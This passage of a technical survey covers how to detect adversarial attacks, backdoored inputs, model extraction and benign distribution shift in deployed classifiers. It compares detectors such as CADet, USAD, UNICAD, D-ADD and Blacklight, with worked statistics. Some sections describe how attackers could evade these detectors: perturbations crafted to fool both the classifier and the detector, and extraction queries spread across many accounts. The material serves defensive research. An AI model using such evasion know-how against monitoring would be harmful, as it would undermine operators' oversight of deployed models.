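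$$\text{score}=m_{in}+\gamma\,m_{out},\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m_{in})}{\mathrm{Var}(m_{out})}}$$

which gives both terms the same variance on normal images. Here $\gamma$ is about 0.22. MMD subtracts the similarity between the two sets, but CADet adds it, because both of its terms should fall when something is wrong. Setting $\gamma$ takes only normal images, so nobody has to guess in advance what the attacks or new classes will look like.

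To get the p-value, CADet counts how many of the 2,000 normal images score lower than the test image, adds one, and divides by 2,001. If 39 score lower, the p-value is 40/2,001, or about 0.02, and a detector with a 5% threshold raises an alarm. The detector will also raise an alarm for about 5% of normal images, as long as they still resemble the 2,000.

### What attacks and new classes change

Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured both similarities on three kinds of attack and two collections of new classes. The attacks were PGD, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. The new classes came from ImageNet-O, whose makers chose objects outside ImageNet's classes that are hard to detect, and from iNaturalist images of plants that are missing from ImageNet.

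The table gives the averages and how far each is below the normal average, in standard deviations of normal images. For example, the in-similarity for PGD falls from 0.972 to 0.954. One standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.000083}=0.0091$, so the fall is 0.018/0.0091, or 2.0 standard deviations.

| Images | In-similarity | Fall | Out-similarity | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ImageNet | 0.972 | | 0.321 | |
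| PGD attack | 0.954 | 2.0 | 0.306 | 0.4 |
| CW attack | 0.954 | 2.0 | 0.302 | 0.5 |
| FGSM attack | 0.948 | 2.6 | 0.311 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.969 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 1.1 |
| iNaturalist | 0.967 | 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.6 |

All three attacks lower in-similarity at least four times as much as out-similarity. FGSM has the largest effect, perhaps because it was allowed to change each pixel by up to 5% of the brightness range, compared with 2% for PGD. For ImageNet-O, by contrast, out-similarity falls more than three times as much as in-similarity. For the iNaturalist plants, both fall slightly and by nearly the same amount.

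### From two measurements to a verdict

CADet adds the two similarities into one score, which hides these patterns. An image with an in-similarity of 0.95 and a weighted out-similarity of 0.07 scores 1.02, and so does one with 0.97 and 0.05. They get the same p-value, even though the first looks more like an attack and the second more like a new class.

An operator could instead give each measurement its own threshold. CADet has no such rule, but the published averages and variances are enough to estimate how one would perform. Suppose the operator labels an image "perturbed" if its in-similarity is below 0.963, "new class" if only its out-similarity is below 0.280, and "normal" otherwise. Each threshold is about one standard deviation below the average for normal images. If both measurements follow bell curves and vary independently, the verdicts would be as follows.

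| Images | "Perturbed" | "New class" | "Normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ImageNet | 16% | 13% | 70% |
| PGD attack | 73% | 4% | 22% |
| FGSM attack | 85% | 3% | 12% |
| ImageNet-O | 27% | 39% | 33% |
| iNaturalist | 33% | 18% | 49% |

The rule labels most attacks correctly and rarely labels one "new class". It does much worse on new classes. It would label a third of the iNaturalist plants "perturbed" and fewer than a fifth "new class". An operator who blocked every "perturbed" image would lose a large share of the images from a legitimate new task, as well as 16% of ordinary traffic.

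Stricter thresholds wrongly label fewer images "perturbed" but miss more true cases. If each threshold flagged only 5% of normal images, the rule would label 13% of the plants "perturbed" and detect 58% of PGD attacks. But it would identify only about 5% of the plants as a new class, which is no better than its error rate on normal images.

These estimates probably exaggerate the overlap. Under the same assumptions, CADet's summed score would have an AUROC of 0.85 for PGD and 0.73 for the plants, but the measured values were 0.95 and 0.83. The real distributions must be easier to separate than independent bell curves. The plants would still be a problem without the bell-curve assumption, because their two measurements fall by almost the same number of standard deviations, so a rule based on which had fallen further would perform close to chance.

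Averaging each measurement over a batch of 25 unrelated images would reduce its random error to a fifth of that for a single image. A fall of 2.0 in one measurement and 0.4 in the other would then be easy to distinguish from falls of 0.5 and 0.6. This works only if the falls have the same cause in most of the batch.

An image can also be both from a new class and adversarially perturbed, in which case both measurements may fall. The rule above would label it "perturbed" because it checks the in-similarity first. If the rule ran the checks in the opposite order, it would label the image "new class", and the operator might add it to the training data. *HALO* (2025) addresses this combination during training. In a small illustrative experiment, it compared models trained on attacked versions of normal data, of unfamiliar data, or of both. Only the last withstood attacks on both its classifications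 and its detection of unfamiliar inputs.

### How well CADet detects each kind

CADet detects attacks better than new classes. Its AUROC was 0.949 for PGD, 0.959 for CW and 0.976 for FGSM, an average of 0.961. The average dropped to 0.766 with features from a network trained on labels.

Feature squeezing, the best competing method in the comparison, averaged 0.929. It filters an image in several ways and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Unlike CADet, it needed examples of attacks for tuning. Such examples can make a large difference, as with a 2019 method that averaged 0.894 on contrastive features when it had them and 0.735 when the team calibrated it on clean images alone.

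CADet detected new classes with an AUROC of 0.823 on ImageNet-O and 0.834 on iNaturalist's plant images, an average of 0.829. ViM, a detector that uses labels, averaged 0.851. On iNaturalist, CADet did worse than simply scoring images by the classifier's highest class probability, which reached 0.886. Applying CADet to features trained with labels raised its AUROC to 0.953 on iNaturalist but lowered it to 0.707 on ImageNet-O.

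Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect the plants' backgrounds are responsible, because contrastive encoders retain background features. If a new plant is photographed in the same sort of grass as the animals in ImageNet, the encoder will represent it similarly to the photographs of those animals. The team suggests altering the backgrounds during training to make the encoder less sensitive to them. The detector would then miss changes that affect only the background, though the team considers these less important in practice. The problem is not specific to CADet. According to *BackMix* (2025), current methods for recognising unknown classes focus on modelling the known and unknown classes and overlook the effect of backgrounds.

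The team used only a ResNet-50 and describes its performance as "insufficient for real-world usage". Larger encoders might do better. Encoding 50 copies of every image takes a lot of computation, although the team found that fewer copies may work nearly as well.

The team computed every perturbation against a separate, pre-trained ResNet-50 classifier, and the perturbations also disrupted the contrastive encoder. This is a fair test against an attacker who wants to fool the deployed classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists. An attacker who does know could look for a perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the altered copies similar to one another. The low in-similarity is a side effect of these attacks, and other attacks may not produce it.

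### Detectors that measure only distance

CADet's in-similarity was its main departure from earlier work. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, had already used contrastive features to detect new classes. Their basic score for an image $x$ with features $z(x)$ is

$$\max_m\ s\big(z(x_m),z(x)\big)\cdot\|z(x)\|$$

where $x_m$ runs over the training images. The first factor is the similarity to the nearest training image, and the second is the length, or norm, of the feature vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, but Tack and colleagues found that contrastive training tends to give familiar inputs longer vectors, so the length contains extra information.

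CSI is also trained to treat strongly altered copies of an image, such as rotated ones, as different images, and to recognise which alteration each copy has received. The rotated copies serve as artificial examples of unfamiliar inputs. One test took a single CIFAR-10 class as normal and measured how well CSI detected the other nine. CSI's AUROC, averaged over the ten choices of normal class, was 0.943, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier method.

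The length of a feature vector is a poor guide to attacks because, according to Guille-Escuret and colleagues, adversarial perturbations usually increase it. Suppose a normal photograph has a similarity of 0.80 to its nearest neighbour and a length of 20. CSI multiplies the two, giving a score of 16. An attack that lowers the similarity to 0.75 but raises the length to 22 gives a score of 16.5, so the attacked image looks slightly more normal than the original. A new class with a similarity of 0.60 and a length of 15 scores only 9, so it is easy to detect. CSI also never compares altered copies of the test image with one another, so it lacks the measurement that responds most to attacks.

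Li, Angelov and Suri (2024), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection*, designed a contrastive detector specifically for attacks. It trains on unlabelled normal images and organises them around prototypes, which are representative images from the densest regions of the feature space. The training combines three losses:

- The first matches two altered copies of each image, using the pair of alterations that the network currently finds hardest to match.
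- The second pulls each image towards its own prototype and away from the others.
- The third keeps images that share a prototype distinguishable from one another, so that the encoder does not discard all the detail within a group.

On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, the full detector accepted 93.8% of clean images and caught 86.8% of attacked ones, averaged over seven attacks. Without the third loss, it accepted 90.4% of clean images and caught 82.8% of attacked ones.

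The detector labels each input as either clean or attacked, and a benign shift makes it raise more false alarms. Li and colleagues trained one version on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It wrongly flagged 4.0% of clean images from CIFAR-100 and 7.9% of clean images from ImageNet-R, while the share of attacks it detected fell from 87.6% to 83.4%. The changes were larger for the strongest competing supervised detector, whose false alarm rate rose from 5.3% to 11.8% and whose detection rate fell from 83.1% to 69.9%. Self-supervised training therefore reduced the effect of the new images but did not eliminate it. One would expect this of any detector that relies on distance from prototypes, since an unfamiliar painting can be as far from them as an attacked photograph.

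### Later detectors and a third verdict

Comparing altered copies of an image is still useful with newer encoders. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) builds a detector on CLIP-style models. The detector describes each image by 43 numbers, most of which summarise how strongly the image matches a bank of general phrases. One of the numbers is the average cosine similarity between the image and three slightly shifted, blurred or recoloured copies, which is close to CADet's in-similarity. A small network learns from clean and attacked examples how to combine the 43 numbers.

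On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, the basic text-matching statistics alone caught 74% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Adding the two measures of stability under small alterations raised this to 88%, more than any other single addition, and the full set of statistics reached 93%. A version of the detector trained only on PGD had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.998 on four other kinds of attack. This is good evidence that attacks disturb the matching of altered copies in more than one type of encoder.

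However, the numerical thresholds do not transfer between the detectors. For one CIFAR-10 image, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report a similarity of 0.68 between the original and its copies, which would be extremely low for CADet. Their detector is also trained only to separate clean from attacked images of the same dataset, so nothing in its training would lead it to treat a new class differently from an attack.

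Another approach uses the deployed classifier's own layers. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) estimate an image's class from its features at each of many layers. They then compare the pattern of estimates with the typical pattern for the class the network finally predicts. A poor match could mean an attack, an unfamiliar input or an ordinary mistake, and the method gives one score for all three.

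That score would be hard to use for telling new data from attacks. Capelli and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images that a vision transformer had classified correctly. The same threshold accepted 34% of photographs of house numbers and 40% of photographs of scenes, both unfamiliar to the model. It also accepted 30% of CW attacks, 53% of PGD attacks and 55% of the model's ordinary mistakes. The rates for the unfamiliar images fall between those for the two attacks, so the score can't separate all attacks from all new data.

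Attacks also differ in how they affect the classifier's confidence. In the same experiments, the CW attack caused low-confidence errors, as unfamiliar images often do, while PGD caused high-confidence ones. A detector based on confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.95 for CW and 0.55 for PGD. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a different method, which flags inputs that a network handles through unusual internal mechanisms. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.982 for PGD but 0.880 for FGSM, the attack that CADet detected best. The images and attack strengths were different, so these figures can't be used to rank the two methods, but they suggest that a pattern learned from one attack will not fit every attack.

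UNICAD gives three verdicts: known class, new class and attack. Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues (2024), in *UNICAD*, obtain the third verdict by trying to repair a suspicious image and then scoring it again:

1. Compare the image's features with labelled prototypes of the known classes. If the similarity to the nearest prototype is high enough, assign that class.
2. If it is more than $m$ standard deviations below the running average, pass the image through a denoising network, which tries to remove any adversarial disturbance.
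3. Compare the repaired image with the prototypes again. If the similarity has recovered, report an attack and assign the class of the repaired image.
4. If the similarity is still low, report a new class and create a prototype for it.

For example, suppose the average similarity is 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.05 and $m$ is 3, so the threshold is 0.65. An image that scores 0.50 goes to the denoiser. UNICAD reports an attack if the denoised version scores 0.78, and a new class if it scores 0.52. The score after denoising is better evidence than a distance alone because it tests whether a small disturbance caused the low score. If one did, removing it should restore the score.

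Lopez Pellicer and colleagues tested UNICAD on CIFAR-10, using DINOv2 features. It classified 92.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 97.6% for DINOv2 without the defence. On images attacked in six ways, UNICAD's accuracy was between 76% and 82%, while the undefended model's ranged from less than 1% to 59%. The team had trained the denoiser only on clean images and FGSM attacks, but it also worked against PGD and CW. To test new classes, they left trucks out of the training data, and UNICAD recognised them as new with 83.4% accuracy. With features from VGG-16, an older network, accuracy was 62.3%. They point out that trucks are similar to cars, which remained among the known classes.

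These results do not show how well UNICAD separates new classes from attacks. The team scored attacked images by whether their final class was right, not by how often UNICAD mistook them for a new class. The method also needs class labels for its prototypes and examples of attacks for its denoiser, so unlabelled inputs alone are not enough.

The result depends on the denoiser, which can fail in two ways. If it makes an unfamiliar truck look more like a car, the similarity rises and UNICAD wrongly reports an attack. If it fails to remove an adversarial perturbation, the similarity stays low and UNICAD wrongly reports a new class. The second mistake is more dangerous because UNICAD then creates a prototype from the attacker's image and afterwards recognises similar images as a known class.

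## Recognising an attack from the behaviour of a batch

A batch provides evidence that a single input cannot, such as the spread of the inputs' features and the order in which the inputs arrived. Several detectors use this evidence to look for signs that attacks tend to leave, whereas the general-purpose tests described earlier respond to any change.

### The spread of the features

An MMD test mainly compares the average positions of two sets of features. *USAD* argues that this makes it poorly suited to detecting attacks. An attack pushes images away from the region of feature space that ordinary images occupy, which can increase or decrease the spread of the features while barely moving their average. In the paper's measurements, attacked batches had a much larger spread than clean ones, but the MMD values of the two groups largely overlapped.

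The paper's remedy is to measure the spread directly. Write $X$ for the features of the reference set and $Y$ for those of the query batch. With a Gaussian kernel $k$, the spread $V$ of a set $Z$ and the variance discrepancy (VD) are

$$V(Z)=1-\frac{1}{|Z|(|Z|-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j),\qquad \mathrm{VD}=\big(V(X)-V(Y)\big)^2$$

The spread is one minus the average similarity between different inputs in the same set. If that similarity is 0.7 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and VD, the squared difference between them, is 0.04. Because the difference is squared, an unusually tight batch also gets a high VD. MMD with a Gaussian kernel would also detect a change in spread, but it needs more inputs.

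### The response to noise

The second statistic in USAD, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how an image's features move when somebody adds random noise to it:

1. Make 200 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of one brightness step out of 255.
2. Pass the copies through the classifier and collect their features.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of those features, which records how far they move and in which directions.
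4. Do the same for every image in the batch and in the reference set, then apply MMD to the two sets of matrices.

If $f(x+\delta_k)$ are the features of the $k$-th of $K$ noisy copies and $\bar f_x$ is their average, the matrix for image $x$ is

$$\Sigma_x=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x+\delta_k)-\bar f_x\big)\big(f(x+\delta_k)-\bar f_x\big)^{\top}$$

The reasoning is that an attacker with a small budget can often only just push an image across the classifier's decision boundary, where a little noise may change the features a lot. This is probably not the whole explanation. PGD can cause very confident mistakes, as Capelli and colleagues found, and confident predictions usually lie far from a boundary. Yet PCD detects strong PGD attacks more easily than weak ones. It can do this because it compares the whole pattern of responses, so any unusual response raises it.

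*USAD* uses a small artificial experiment to show that VD and PCD measure different things. The classifier has only two input coordinates and a straight decision boundary. Scattering the query points more widely without moving them closer to the boundary raised VD from 0.004 to 0.218 and left PCD at zero. Moving the points closer to the boundary while keeping their spread fixed raised PCD from zero to 1.64 and left VD at about 0.003.

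### Combining the two statistics

USAD combines the statistics into one number:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD}&\mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\mathrm{VD}\\ \mathrm{PCD}\end{pmatrix}$$

To get $\hat\Sigma$, the detector repeatedly draws two separate groups from the clean reference images, computes VD and PCD between them, and records how much each statistic varies and how strongly they vary together. The inverse of $\hat\Sigma$ gives less weight to a statistic that is noisy on clean data and prevents the detector from counting the same evidence twice. For example, if VD is 3 and PCD is 2, each in units of its own standard deviation, $T$ is $3^2+2^2=13$ when the two are uncorrelated on clean data, but 9.3 when their correlation is 0.5.

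A permutation test with 100 random splits then sets the threshold at a significance level of 5%, keeping $\hat\Sigma$ fixed throughout.

USAD takes its features from the second-to-last layer of the protected classifier, so it needs no separate encoder, but the operator must have access to the model's internals. It also needs no examples of attacks. The methods in the previous sections used self-supervised encoders instead, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that MMD on supervised features barely detected attacked photographs. USAD's results suggest that a classifier's features contain traces of an attack and that MMD is a poor way to find them. This comparison is rough because the images and attack strengths differed.

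### How small a batch can be

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, with each pixel changed by at most 4/255. With ten images in the batch, USAD detected every attack. SAMMD, an MMD test on the same kind of features, detected 29% and needed 50 images to reach 83%. USAD's advantage came from VD, which also detected every attack with ten images, while PCD detected 49%.

These numbers are lower in harder settings. On ImageNet, with batches of 50 and the same attack strength, *USAD* reports a power of 99%, compared with 45% for SAMMD. When the attacker could change each pixel by only one brightness step, the figures were 22% and 9%. Neither PCD nor VD works best in every setting. Against FGSM on a vision transformer, PCD detected every attacked batch, while VD detected 53% to 81% of them, depending on the attack's strength.

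An attacker's inputs will often reach the model mixed with other people's. The table gives the share of 50-image CIFAR-10 batches that each test flagged for different mixes of attacked and clean images.

| Clean images in the batch | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 34% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 14% | 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 5% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
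| All | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

When 80% of the images in a batch were clean, VD alone had more than twice the power of the combination. PCD's detection rate was then close to its false-alarm rate, so it added mostly noise. An operator who expects attacks to be rare might do better with VD alone, which is also about eight times faster on CIFAR-10 because it skips the noisy copies.

Larger batches help less than one might expect. If a fraction $\eta$ of the batch is adversarial, the evidence grows roughly with

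$$\eta^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}$$

where $n$ is the number of reference images and $m$ the number of queries. Halving the share of attacked images therefore requires four times as much data, and with $n$ fixed at 100 the fraction on the right can never exceed 100. Going from 50 to 1,000 queries raises it only from 33 to 91, so the operator would also need a larger reference set.

In a test with a stronger attack and 100 reference images, USAD's power rose from 65% with 50 queries to 96% with 1,000 when one image in ten was adversarial. At one in twenty, it rose from 15% to 40%. At one in a hundred, it was 7% even with 1,000 queries, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

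An alarm applies to the whole batch, but the operator can split both statistics into contributions from individual images and inspect the images starting with those that contribute most. The guarantee on false alarms doesn't extend to that ranking.

### Ordinary photographs from a new collection

These results do not show that the tests recognise attacks in particular, since any new data could change the spread of the features or their response to noise. *USAD* tests this with CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs in the same ten classes. It draws 30 reference sets of 100 CIFAR-10 images and compares each with 100 batches of 50 images, either clean photographs from CIFAR-10.1 or CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD. It tests the two statistics separately.

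At the usual 5% threshold, PCD flagged 7.8% of the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.8%. Both flagged every attacked batch. The scores of clean and attacked batches hardly overlapped, with AUROCs of 0.9996 for PCD and 1.0000 for VD. This is why, as noted earlier, both statistics still caught more than 99.5% of the attacks when false alarms on CIFAR-10.1 were held at 1%.

That is the most direct evidence so far that a label-free test can flag an attack without also flagging a benign shift. But the benign shift was very mild. The MMD test of Guille-Escuret and colleagues also rarely detected it with 50 images from each collection and supervised features. VD and PCD may therefore have low false-alarm rates more because the photographs are similar than because of any special property of the statistics. The experiment also covers only one attack at one strength. A weaker attack would produce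 lower scores, closer to those of the benign batches.

Another weakness of the 1% threshold is that the team set it using CIFAR-10.1 batches, whose shift they had already identified as benign. An operator who faces an unfamiliar shift has no such examples. The paper suggests tests that tolerate a set amount of change, but someone would still have to choose the amount.

Larger benign shifts could easily alter both quantities. A classifier groups images of the same class together, so if a customer uploads only pictures of cats, the batch will probably have an unusually small spread, which raises VD. Blurred or badly lit photographs may fall close to a decision boundary and raise PCD. The paper states that its statistics are "not formally specific to adversarial attacks" and may also flag benign shifts that change the same quantities.

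### Noise of increasing strength

Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, used noise to separate attacks from drift in intrusion detection. The systems they studied classify network traffic or Android apps as benign or malicious, and need regular retraining because new applications and malware keep appearing. The team assumed that an attacker had already planted a backdoor that makes the model classify malicious traffic as benign whenever it contains a certain trigger. The operator wants to keep the new traffic for retraining and discard anything with the trigger.

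For network traffic, the method tests each sample as follows:

1. Rank the sample's features by how much they influence the model's decision.
2. Replace the most influential ones with values from a random malicious training sample. The number of replaced features is the strength of the noise.
3. Repeat this 100 times and average the model's raw score for "malicious".
4. Do the same at strengths from 0 to 200, and compute how far the average has moved from its value without noise, in per cent.

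If the score rises from −2 to 1, for instance, it has changed by 150%. A sample with the trigger should change the most, because the model classifies it as benign based on a few features. Once the noise overwrites them, the model classifies the sample as malware. Drifting traffic should change less because no single pattern determines its classification, though its score is less stable than that of familiar traffic.

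The results followed this order when the team left Gmail traffic out of the training data and treated it as drift. With 100 features replaced, the average change was about 225% for samples with the trigger, 150% for Gmail, and between 25% and 75% for familiar traffic. On Android apps, with rare malware families as the drift, samples with the trigger again changed most, followed by drifting samples.

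The averages make the separation look easier than it is for individual samples. Yudin and colleagues got the best results with a threshold between 140% and 160%, but at a strength of 100 the average Gmail sample was at about 150%. Such a threshold could therefore reject much of the legitimate new traffic at that strength. Percentages also exaggerate small movements when the original score is near zero. A move from −0.5 to 0.5 is a 200% change, but the larger move from −2 to 1 is only a 150% change.

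When the team treated Tinba, a family of botnet malware, as the drift instead, its samples responded to noise just as familiar traffic did, while samples with the trigger still stood out. This suits an operator who only wants to block attacks, because the filter would let the drifting traffic through. But the operator would need a separate test to detect the drift.

The team also tested detectors built for only one of the two problems. DUBIOUS, an earlier noise test for backdoors, stores the typical responses of known clean samples and rejects any sample whose response differs. Its error rate was 32% on the familiar network traffic and 72% once Gmail traffic was added. CADE, the distance-based drift detector described earlier, could not separate poisoned Android apps from drifting ones because both were scattered throughout its feature space.

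### Queries from one account

In model stealing, an attacker sends many inputs to a commercial model and uses its answers to train a copy. The attacker's images may be ordinary photographs, with no perturbation for a noise test to disturb. They also do not make the model fail, but the operator still has to decide whether an account with unusual inputs is malicious or merely new.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, make that decision from each account's most recent queries, usually 16 or 32 of them. Their detector groups the queries by predicted class and compares each group with the training images of that class, using the same Fréchet distance as DriftLens. If $n_c$ of the $N$ queries fall in class $c$ and their distance from the training images is $d_c$, the account's score is

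$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\,d_c$$

Comparing a user's inputs with the training data class by class prevents false alarms over an unusual mix of classes. If a user sends only photographs of cats, the detector compares them only with the training photographs of cats. A simpler version that ignored the classes did badly when innocent users sent inputs from only a few classes.

A further step adjusts for changes in the appearance of familiar objects, such as a new background or resolution. It moves each query's features $f$ towards the average features $\mu_c$ of the classes that the model considers likely:

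$$f_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)f+\alpha\sum_c p_c\,\mu_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. For example, suppose a feature has a value of 4 and its averages for two classes are 0 and 10. If the model gives the first class a probability of 0.9, the feature moves to 2.5. If the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, the feature only moves to 4.5. The step therefore helps most when the model recognises the object despite its changed appearance. It could also hide some adversarial examples, because if an attack causes a confident mistake, the step would move the features towards the wrong class.

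Mei and colleagues tested the detector on innocent users whose images came from a different source than the training data. For a model trained on MNIST digits, the innocent users sent handwritten digits from another dataset, USPS, and the thief sent pictures of clothing. For a CIFAR-10 model, the innocent users sent photographs from STL-10, which shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, and the thief sent CIFAR-100 images. The last column gives the share of the thief's queries that the detector missed when it accepted 95% of the innocent ones.

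| Model | Innocent queries | AUROC | Thief's queries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | USPS, all ten digits | 0.995 | 2.0% |
| MNIST | USPS, three digits | 0.989 | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | 0.990 | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, three classes | 0.994 | 3.0% |

A detector that used only the model's confidence in each query missed about 57% of the thief's queries in all four cases.

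These are strong results for benign shifts, but the innocent users always sent familiar classes in a new style, while the thief sent mostly unfamiliar classes. The experiment therefore shows that D-ADD can tell a change of style from a change of content, but not that it can recognise bad intentions. An honest customer with a new task would also send unfamiliar classes, and would look like the thief. Mei and colleagues explicitly assume that innocent queries resemble the training data more than malicious ones do.

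A false alarm would be hard for the customer to notice, because D-ADD answers suspicious queries with random labels. With this defence, a stolen copy of the CIFAR-10 model was 12% accurate, close to guessing, compared with 87% without it. The defended model lost no accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but the team does not report how many random answers an innocent user with shifted images would get.

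### Near-duplicate queries

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can still build an adversarial example by repeatedly changing an image slightly and checking the model's answer. This can take tens of thousands of very similar queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing the features of past queries and measuring the average distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours among them. If the distance falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the operator can block the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they were submitted as queries in random order.

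This detector flags inputs that are too close to one another, regardless of how far they are from the reference set. Photographs of an unfamiliar plant would not trigger it unless somebody kept sending nearly the same photograph. It is therefore a much better guide to the cause of a change than distance from normal data, but only for attacks that use repeated queries. It would miss an adversarial example that an attacker prepares on another model and submits once.

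*Blacklight* (2020) points out that the original detector reset after each detection and caught only a small share of an attack's queries, so an attacker with several accounts could continue the attack. Blacklight compares short fingerprints of parts of each image with those of all earlier queries from any account. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences of this kind have cut the success rate of leading query-based attacks to as low as 0%.

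Security camera footage can trigger false alarms in stateful detectors, which look for similar queries, because consecutive stills of an empty corridor are almost identical. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, ran Blacklight on streams of 5,000 varied photographs, 2,000 camera stills and a series of attack queries. With its default settings, it flagged on average 31% of the benign images in the CIFAR-10 experiments and 42% in the ImageNet ones, mostly stills. Retuning it removed the false alarms, but the share of attack queries it detected fell to 67% for CIFAR-10 and 54% for ImageNet.

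Lee and colleagues add a second check that uses the order of the model's answers. An attacker chooses each query in response to the previous answer, so the probability of the original class tends to drift as the attack progresses. The probabilities for an unchanging camera scene should vary without a pattern. The team applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures how strongly values in a sequence depend on earlier ones:

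$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between answers $k$ steps apart. If the test uses 15 queries and compares only neighbouring answers ($k = 1$), a correlation of 0.6 gives a $Q$ of 6.6 and a p-value of about 0.01. This is below the threshold of 0.025, so the detector reports an attack. A correlation of 0.3 gives a p-value of 0.2, so the detector does not report an attack.

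With both checks, the detector found nearly all the attack queries. It flagged no benign images in the CIFAR-10 experiments and 6% in the ImageNet ones. The team had shuffled the camera stills in these streams, which removes any trend over time, but in a separate test with successive stills, the detector flagged none of the sequences. It could still fail on a scene that changes steadily, such as when dusk falls or a car approaches the camera, because the model's confidence may drift much as it does during an attack.

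### Accounts that act together

A thief can also spread the queries over many accounts so that each account looks ordinary. The operator then has to test the combined traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats a window of queries to a language model as a mixture of benign and malicious traffic, and calibrates its test by comparing benign windows with one another. But benign windows can differ a lot. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), an MMD test applied to real chatbot traffic raised a false alarm in 11.6% of cases, against a target of 1%.

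Khilar built a monitor that looks for groups of accounts whose queries concentrate on the same topics, and calibrated it on whole past weeks. In one test, 50 accounts jointly sent maths questions from a dataset, as someone might to train a copy of the model. The monitor detected them in 86% of the weeks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. It also raised an alarm in 87% to 88% of the weeks when Khilar simulated an innocent customer using three or ten accounts to test the model on a standard set of school maths problems.

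No better statistic can solve this if the innocent group's queries really are indistinguishable from the thief's. Suppose such a group is active in a share $\pi$ of all weeks without an attack. Any test that detects the thief with probability $\beta$ must flag the innocent group equally often, so its false-alarm rate is at least $\pi\beta$. To keep that rate below $\alpha$, the test's power must satisfy

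$$\beta\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If an innocent customer runs a benchmark in one week out of 20 and the operator allows false alarms in 1% of weeks, the test can detect at most 20% of the attacks that look like a benchmark run.

The operator can get more evidence by interfering with the traffic. Khilar simulated slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether the group's work moved to other accounts. The test exposed every campaign that reassigned its queries. But some legitimate teams also switch accounts automatically when one becomes slow, and the test flagged a simulated team that did this in 82% to 98% of runs.

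## Testing whether a shift harms the model, whatever caused it

An operator often can't tell from unlabelled inputs what caused a shift, but can still ask whether the model gives correct answers. A drop in accuracy requires action whether the cause is a new scanner or an attacker, but if accuracy hasn't fallen, the operator can ignore an alarm over something like new viewing angles.

### Checking with a few labels

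Rabanser and colleagues suggested a rough check that uses few labels. The operator trains a second classifier to distinguish new inputs from reference inputs, then asks an expert to label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. Because the expert labels only the inputs that changed most, the check tends to overestimate the overall harm. If those inputs make up 1% of the traffic, the model could get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy overall.

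Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the error rate itself as labels arrive, immediately or after a delay. Their test raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

Here $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate on reference data, $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on its average error over the first $t$ labelled inputs after deployment, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. Suppose the model gets 10% of 1,000 reference inputs wrong. In the paper's simulations, $U$ was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error for a sample of that size. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds once the operator can be confident that the new error rate exceeds about 17.5%.

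An ordinary confidence bound would be wrong too often if the operator recomputed it after every input. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen $\delta$. The guarantee also holds if the new data keep drifting, but $L_t$ then refers to the average since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can mask a recent rise. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 inputs and then jumps to 50%, the average takes about 2,300 more inputs to reach 17.5%. Starting a fresh test at every time point avoids this delay but guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ inputs, or 1,000 inputs for $\delta=0.001$.

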